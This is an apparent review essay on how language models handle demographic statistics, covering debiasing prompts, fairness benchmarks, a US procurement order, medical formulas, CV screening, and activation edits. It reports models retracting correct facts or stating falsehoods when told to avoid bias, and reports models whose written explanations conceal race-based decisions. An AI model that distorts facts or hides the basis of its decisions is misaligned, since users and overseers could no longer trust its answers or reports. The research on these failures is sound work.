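The best evidence of denial comes from changing the instructions. Wang and colleagues added four prompts that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", to the questions for three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, much more on the normative benchmarks but also on most of the factual ones. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither women nor men were.

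Ignorance cannot easily explain these reversals, because the model had answered correctly without the prompt. Chance could explain a few of them, but not a decline across most of the benchmarks. Some may still reflect obedience rather than dishonesty. The longest of the four prompts included a statement that taking protected characteristics into account was illegal, and an instruction to answer as if the question had not mentioned any. A question about women's share of an occupation makes no sense if the reference to women is ignored, so "neither" may be the closest a model can get to following that instruction. The shorter prompts give less justification for changing the answer, since reporting a labour statistic accurately is not relying on a stereotype.

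The asylum benchmark was an exception, as the prompts tended to raise scores there. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model prompted to be unbiased was more likely to say that a persecuted group could argue for asylum than to say that neither group could.

The researchers also saw errors in ordinary chat. In January 2025, they asked Claude whether the army could require John to do more push-ups than Mary, and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. Claude replied that the fitness requirements were now gender-neutral, which was false. After a similar warning, Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. These are anecdotes, and Claude's answer could have been a factual mistake unrelated to the warning.

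Prompts that encouraged the models to recognise differences raised DiffAware on the normative benchmarks but changed it little on the factual ones. They also generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models began to identify differences that did not exist. Wang and colleagues think letting a model look up the answer may be more promising for factual questions.

A low score on the normative benchmarks is not evidence of dishonesty. On one benchmark, the correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. Someone who opposes affirmative action could disagree without being wrong about any fact. For this reason, Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values fit their purpose rather than average scores across all of them.

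### Whether factual accuracy limits fairness

*FACT-OR-FAIR* seems to support a more pessimistic view. Huang and colleagues collected 19 American statistics on subjects such as income, crime and life expectancy, and asked six language models which group had the highest or lowest value. The models chose between men and women, or between Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. GPT-4o, which scored highest of the six on race, gave the right answer 95.6% of the time for gender and 54.6% for race, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. Its errors on race look more like gaps in knowledge than a failure to acknowledge group differences, because the questions did not offer "no difference" as an option. Huang and colleagues suggest that official sources define racial groups inconsistently, which would make the questions harder.

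Other questions were about individuals. In one, a supermarket security guard has to judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. The prompt included only each person's name, age, gender and race. Huang and colleagues consider a model fairer if it chooses evenly between groups over many such questions, because a group statistic should not determine a judgement about a person.

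They measure evenness by entropy, which is highest when every option is equally likely. Suppose that a question has k options and the model gives the right answer with probability a. The wrong answers share the remaining probability, 1 − a, and they add the most entropy if they share it equally. Dividing by log k, the highest possible entropy, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

maximum evenness = [−a log a − (1 − a) log((1 − a) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ log k

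If a model is right 90% of the time on a question with two options, its evenness can be at most 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47, using logarithms to base 2. With four options, the limit is 0.31. With perfect accuracy, it is 0. The same limits apply to the average over a set of questions. A model can also fall well below the limit. If it always gets the same nine out of ten questions right and the other one wrong, its accuracy is 90% but its evenness is 0.

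Huang and colleagues present this as a trade-off between factuality and fairness. The mathematics is correct, but the bound applies to one set of questions at a time. Low evenness on factual questions is not unfair. A model that names the same sex every time someone asks which has the longer life expectancy is being consistent. Accuracy on these questions does not limit evenness on questions about individuals, so the bound does not show that knowing statistics conflicts with treating individuals fairly.

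Their own results for GPT-4o show this clearly. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the group statistic and how even its choices were.

| Question | Matches, gender | Evenness, gender | Matches, race | Evenness, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which group? | 95.6% | 0.03 | 54.6% | 0.04 |
| Which person? | 54.4% | 0.97 | 29.7% | 0.94 |
| Which person, after stating the statistic? | 63.9% | 0.84 | 47.1% | 0.82 |

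GPT-4o knew nearly all the gender statistics and still chose almost evenly between men and women when it had to pick a person. The questions about individuals do contain a conflict, since nobody can follow the statistic 90% of the time and also choose evenly. This is the familiar dispute over statistical discrimination, and making a model ignorant of the statistics would not settle it. The scoring also gives no special credit for replying that nobody can tell from such a profile who is likely to shoplift, which may be the best answer.

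The last row of the table is more worrying because GPT-4o followed the statistic more often, especially for race, when the prompt first stated which groups had the highest and lowest rates. A model may therefore keep a statistic out of its judgements until someone mentions it. Madva similarly distinguishes knowing a stereotype from having it come to mind. However, a user who states a statistic just before asking for a judgement seems to invite the model to use it, so the shift may partly reflect a reasonable reading of the request.

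All these results come from models released by the end of 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. DiffAware scores did not rise with general knowledge, so greater capability alone is no reason to assume that current models do better. Repeating the tests on current models, with and without the debiasing prompts, would show whether these models still retract correct answers.

### What the US government requires

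The US government has made truthful answers a condition of its contracts for language models. President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It cites the Gemini images, without naming Gemini, and another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. Agencies may buy only models that developers have built according to two principles:

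- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

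The order also condemns the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". Denying that most nurses are women would clearly be distortion. Declining to say what share of nurses are women could count as suppression, but it is less clear whether an open refusal would breach the truth-seeking principle, which requires only that answers be truthful.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report answers that break the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. Agencies may ask for more, such as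 the model's standing instructions or its results on tests of bias. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and under the order the vendor must then pay for removing the system. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors are allowed to evaluate their own models, and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok also doubts that anyone can enforce a truthfulness requirement, because language models reproduce patterns in their training data and have no mechanism for determining what is factual. This problem is serious for disputed history or policy analysis but much less serious for demographic statistics, because an agency can ask a model what share of nurses are women and compare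 the answer with the government's own tables.

The guidance does not require such a test, and the bias tests it mentions could work against the order's purpose. If vendors submit scores from the kind of benchmark most common in Wang and colleagues' review, a model could appear unbiased by denying real differences. Wang and colleagues' factual benchmarks would suit the truth-seeking principle better. Their normative benchmarks would probably fail the neutrality principle, because the order classes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology and one of them presupposes that affirmative action is right.

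Agencies were still putting the order into practice in late 2026. In June, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, proposed a contract clause with its own section on unbiased AI. The lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted that the clause would also bind developers with no direct government contract. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the proposal, including the principles on unbiased AI, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The agency issued the clause shortly before 6 October, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). The OMB had exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Later in October, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on both principles, according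 to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

Developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Vendors can meet the order's requirement for transparency about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's specifications, standing instructions or test results. But a specification is only evidence of what the developer intended. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for pictures of people in a particular historical context should get accurate ones, but Google's model had produced inaccurate ones.

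### True figures without their causes

A model can also mislead people with a correct figure. Suppose that in two groups, 0.2% of people under 65 and 4% of older people die each year. In group A, 30% of people are over 65, compared with 10% in group B. The overall death rate is then 1.34% in group A and 0.58% in group B. A chatbot that reports only that group A's death rate is more than twice group B's is telling the truth, but many readers will conclude that group A is less healthy, though a 40-year-old faces the same risk in either group. *FACT-OR-FAIR* defines the mortality rate as deaths divided by population, with no adjustment for age, so a model could answer its question correctly and still leave readers with this impression.

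Sometimes a model only has to say what the figure measures. For their question about crime, Huang and colleagues divided the number of offenders in FBI data by the population. Biased policing can distort such data, so a model could add "according to police records" without committing to any theory of crime.

Explaining a group difference is more contentious than reporting it. Liu and colleagues cite the argument that when language presents race, rather than racism, as the source of racial injustice, it affects which solutions seem appropriate. On this view, a chatbot that gives Black and white poverty rates without mentioning discrimination encourages a false explanation. But the US order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to, so a vendor might worry that it would lose a contract if its chatbot mentioned discrimination. The truth-seeking principle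 nevertheless supports mentioning discrimination where good evidence shows that it contributes to a difference, because omitting a well-supported cause for political reasons would itself be a distortion.

A user who asks for one number does not always need an explanation. Someone who wants the share of nurses who are women for a staffing report is unlikely to draw a harmful conclusion from it, and a history of nursing would only distract them. A model has the most reason to add a cause when the evidence for it is good and the user could easily make a specific mistake without it, such as overlooking the ages of groups A and B. Where researchers disagree about the causes, the model can say so briefly. It should also be consistent about when it gives explanations. If it explains one group's high arrest rate by poverty but reports another's without comment, each answer may be accurate, but a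 user who sees both could infer a difference between the groups that the evidence may not support. A developer can check for this by swapping the groups in the question, provided the same explanation applies to both.

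## Keeping the knowledge while limiting its use

A chatbot can retain the fact that 87% of American nurses are women without treating a nurse of unstated gender as a woman. Models could handle other group statistics the same way, keeping what they have learned but using it only where it is relevant and the rules allow it. Someone then has to decide which uses qualify and limit the model to them.

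Four questions from earlier sections help with that decision:

- Is the statistic accurate for the people in question?
- Does evidence about the individual screen it off?
- Who bears the errors?
- Does using the statistic change the figures that people collect later?

### Invented patients and real ones

The case for using group statistics is strongest in medicine, because some diseases are much more common in some groups. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 to invent 1,000 patients for each of 18 diseases and compared them with real American patients. For sarcoidosis, in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs, GPT-4 made 966 of the 1,000 patients Black.

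Black Americans do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis. *Sarcoidosis in America* (2016) found 141.4 cases per 100,000 African Americans, 49.8 per 100,000 white people and 21.7 per 100,000 Hispanic people. If 13% of the population is Black, 61% is white, and the other 26% all have the Hispanic rate, then a group of 100,000 people would include about 18 Black patients, 30 white patients and 6 others, so 34% of patients would be Black.

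On these figures, a model that always produced the most likely patient would have produced only white patients. GPT-4 instead produced patients from the group that most distinguishes sarcoidosis patients from other people, much as Bordalo and colleagues' theory of representativeness predicts for human memory.

Suppose a student knows that about 54 in 100,000 people have sarcoidosis, but has learned who they are only from GPT-4's patients. By Bayes' rule, the student would calculate a Black person's risk as:

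P(sarcoidosis given Black) = 0.966 × 54.4 per 100,000 ÷ 0.13 = 404 per 100,000

The same calculation for everyone else, 0.034 × 54.4 ÷ 0.87, gives about 2 per 100,000. Now suppose a patient's X-ray shows something that is 500 times as common in people with sarcoidosis as in people without it. The X-ray multiplies the odds of the disease by 500:

| Patient | Real risk per 100,000 | Risk from GPT-4's patients | Probability after X-ray, real risk | Probability after X-ray, GPT-4's patients |
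|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 141 | 404 | 41% | 67% |
| Not Black | 41 | 2 | 17% | 1% |

Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the probability of sarcoidosis exceeds 10%. With the real figures, both patients would get one, so race would not affect the decision. With the figures from GPT-4's patients, only the Black patient would. All the missed cases would be among people who are not Black, who make up two thirds of the patients in this example. Black patients would be more likely to be told they have sarcoidosis when they have something else. Race would add little information once the doctor had a biopsy result, but this would only help patients who get a biopsy.

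The real statistic is also uncertain. Hena (2020), in *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology*, lists American studies in which the rate of new cases was about two to four times as high for Black people as for white people. Hena suggests that doctors may discount Black patients' symptoms until the disease is severe, which would affect the records. But no study comes close to the ratio of about 190 implied by GPT-4's patients.

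GPT-4's own diagnoses need not follow those rates. Zack and colleagues tested them separately with 19 teaching cases, chosen so that the list of possible diagnoses should not depend on race or gender. In one, a sexually active teenager with a sore throat had mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked this diagnosis first every time for white patients, but only 84% of the time for Black men and 64% of the time for Hispanic and Asian men. Otherwise it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Across all the cases, it recommended advanced imaging, such as a CT scan, 9% less often for Black patients than for white ones. This difference could feed back into the statistics, because patients who don't get scans will have fewer diseases on record.

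Other studies disagree. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) cites one that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

Instructions did not correct the demographics of the patients GPT-4 invented. When Zack and colleagues asked it to consider how common each disease was in each group, little changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black people for every disease, regardless of actual prevalence.

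Models that reason at length before answering did not do better either. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. For the typical disease, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The researchers read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 patients and found phrases such as "more prevalent in", but no figures. The model seems to have relied on a generic, a statement that gives no rate. But its written reasoning doesn't directly measure its internal representations, so it may have encoded better figures that it didn't use.

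### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors assess kidney disease by how fast the kidneys filter blood. This rate is hard to measure, so they usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, recount how the standard formulas came to include race. The first, from 1999, raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients, and a later one raised it by 16%. The stated reason was that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception.

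The adjustment mattered most for transplants. American patients can qualify for waiting time once their estimate falls to 20. The 16% increase would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so the patient had to get sicker before waiting time could begin. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant lists, has required a formula without race since July 2022.

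Race did carry some information. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* reports that removing it from creatinine formulas caused misclassification, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in body composition. But estimates based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, showed no significant bias for Black participants even without using race, so race added no further information once cystatin C was known. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), an English study, found no evidence that formulas with cystatin C were less accurate for any ethnic group. It also found that dropping the adjustment for Black patients from the older formulas did not significantly reduce their accuracy. An adjustment based on American patients may therefore have had little value in England, which is the kind of error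 Munton warned about.

Overestimating kidney function delays a transplant, while underestimating it can deprive a cancer patient of an effective dose, because doctors adjust some drugs to kidney function. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. Removing race from the older formula increased the number of patients who would have had their dose adjusted or been ineligible for the drug. The increase ranged from 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. A hospital that drops race without adding a better test may therefore help some Black patients and harm others.

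Using the formula changed who received kidneys, though it did not change how creatinine relates to kidney function. Since January 2023, hospitals have had to restore the waiting time that Black candidates lost. According to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 years by June 2025. The American Kidney Fund's *Removing race kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* puts the effect at about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients.

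To restore the time, staff had to look for old results that were above 20 only with the race adjustment. At the Chicago hospital that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 patients got time back, while 104 had no suitable laboratory records. Staff could not have corrected the injustice without knowing how the old formula worked. Similarly, a language model that has learned the formula from older medical texts should be able to explain a result from 2015 without applying the adjustment to a patient today.

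### Removing race and gender while a model reads a CV

Employers have less reason to want group statistics, because they can learn far more about an applicant's skills from a CV than from a name. American law also forbids them to discriminate by race or sex. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether language models would follow instructions to ignore race and sex. It used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white man or woman.

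The instructions worked with short prompts. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Removing language about diversity from the description of Meta's culture made little difference.

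Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal vectors as they read the CVs. The method has four steps, which they carried out separately for race and gender at every layer:

1. Run the model on invented texts about people from two groups, and average its vectors for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u.
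3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along u, and find the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a CV, move each vector, v, to the midpoint along u:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the two averages lie at 5 and 1 along it, so b is 3. The vector (4, 5) lies at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5, or 6.4. The edit subtracts 3.4 × u, which leaves (1.96, 2.28), a vector that lies at 3. The edit moves every vector to 3, whatever the applicant's name. A simpler edit would move them all to 0, but that can be far from anything the model normally produces, and it badly damaged two of the four models. Unlike LEACE, neither edit guarantees that the attribute can't be recovered with a linear probe.

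In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap had risen from 2 to 11 points with the realistic details, and the edit brought it close to zero. Across all the tests, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The table shows the loss in general ability, measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
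| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

MMLU doesn't test demographic statistics, so we can't tell from these scores whether an edited model could still give the share of nurses who are women. But the edit doesn't change the model's weights, so an employer could switch the edit on for CVs and off for a question about the workforce. That comes close to keeping the knowledge while limiting its use.

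The experiment does not show that the models were following a statistic. If they were, the statistic would have to show Black and female applicants outperforming white and male applicants with the same CV. The errors disadvantaged white and male applicants. With a gap of 11 percentage points, 110 of every 1,000 white applicants would miss an interview they would have got with a different name. If many employers used the same model, its decisions could also feed back into applicants' skills, as in Coate and Loury's economic model. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the edited models treated the groups alike, but not whether they chose better candidates.

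### What a voice assistant should do with a voice

Some language models take speech as input, and a voice often suggests the speaker's sex and rough age. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, propose that a model should act on these cues only when the user explicitly asks it to. They tested eight speech models for both personalisation and stereotyping. In the personalisation tests, they instructed the model to tailor its answer to the speaker, for instance by explaining something to a child in simpler language or choosing between a men's and a women's razor. In the stereotyping test, they played the model a sentence and had it choose a continuation, without asking it to consider who was speaking.

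The table gives results for elderly speakers. In the last two columns, 50% means that a model chose stereotyped continuations as often as ones that went against the stereotype.

| Model | Identifies elderly speakers | Stereotyped choices, voice only | Stereotyped choices, age also stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
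| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

Voxtral may have seemed fair only because it rarely recognised that a speaker was old. Qwen3-Omni could recognise elderly speakers when asked, but hardly used this information until the prompt stated the speaker's age. A developer who tested only with voices could conclude that both models were safe, and then introduce stereotyping by adding users' ages from their account profiles.

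The models also failed to use the cues when they should have. On health questions whose answers depend on sex, they chose the right version 83% of the time for female voices and 32% for male ones, because they favoured the women's version whoever was speaking. Stating the speaker's sex in the text made them highly accurate. But stating sex or age also made them stereotype more when nobody had asked them to personalise, so they had not learned when the information was relevant.

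Requiring an explicit request is a sensible default, since a voice is unreliable evidence of age or sex and users can say who they are. An assistant that guessed from voice would misjudge people whose voices are unusual for their sex or age. Using the statistics could also change them. If an assistant recommends basic phones to older callers, sales figures will eventually show that older people buy basic phones.

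However, the rule is too strict in some cases. An assistant that hears a young child ask how to mix cleaning products should take the child's age into account without being told to. In other cases, the assistant does not need to guess. If someone asks for the normal range of a blood test, it can give the figures for both sexes.

### When a model fails to register race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a case where not registering race seemed to make a model less fair, contrary to the assumption behind removing race from a model's representations. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version trained further to be a safe assistant. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with words such as "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with such words, without mentioning race.

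| Prompt | Biased answers, base | Biased answers, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score about 0% on the explicit prompts and 50% on the implicit ones. Safety training made the model reject the stereotype when asked about it, but follow it more often in the pairing task. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the researchers found that the assistant version represented "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts mainly as colours. They suggest that a model has to represent race before its training against racial bias takes effect.

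To test this, they took the smaller model's vectors for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model answered the implicit prompts. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced biased answers to 42.4%. That training may have done more than restore the model's awareness of race, since the example answers also described racial inequality. Training all the layers also made the model fail to give a clear answer to 16.8% of a set of questions about bias, up from 0.7%. Training only the early layers kept this to 3.7%.

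The pairing task may not measure racial bias. If the model took "black" to be a colour, it may have drawn on the colour's associations with guns and guilt, not on a belief about Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. But when they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, only 38.5% of the larger assistant's answers were biased, which is below chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that being unaware of race makes a model treat Black people worse, but better evidence that a learned restraint can depend on the model recognising the situation it applies to.

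This is compatible with the hiring results. The names on the CVs made race easy for the models to recognise, instructions failed to stop it from affecting their decisions, and removing it helped. In the pairing task, the models did not recognise a racial meaning, so there was no influence of that kind to remove. An edit that hides race could remove both an unwanted influence and a useful restraint, and developers would have to test which effect is larger in each task.

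### Hidden failures and proxies

A limit on use can fail without anyone noticing. When Karvonen and Marks asked commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gap between Black and white applicants disappeared, but it came back when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanations that mentioned race or gender, even among 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. A manager who read the explanations one at a time would have seen no sign of bias.

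Hiding names is not enough, because other details can reveal the same information. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, some models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white.

Deleting what a model knows about groups would not solve either problem. Erasure can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did when the gender gap returned in the occupation classifier. A model with no concept of race could still learn to link Morehouse directly to success in a job, and only someone who knows that Morehouse is a historically Black college would think to test for that link.

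A better response to hidden failures is to compare the model's decisions on matched applications, using the full prompt the employer will use, and to repeat the comparison whenever the prompt or model changes. This would have caught the failures in the hiring experiment, though it can miss proxies that nobody thinks to vary.

There is also some evidence that internal edits can reduce bias that comes through proxies. Karvonen and Marks found the race direction using texts that never mentioned these colleges, yet removing it also reduced the bias between them. In this test and one with a highly selective employer, gaps of up to 7.6 points typically fell below 2.5. They acknowledge that colleges also differ in prestige and location, so race may not explain the whole gap. Removing everything correlated with race could also hide what an applicant had studied, which an employer is entitled to consider.
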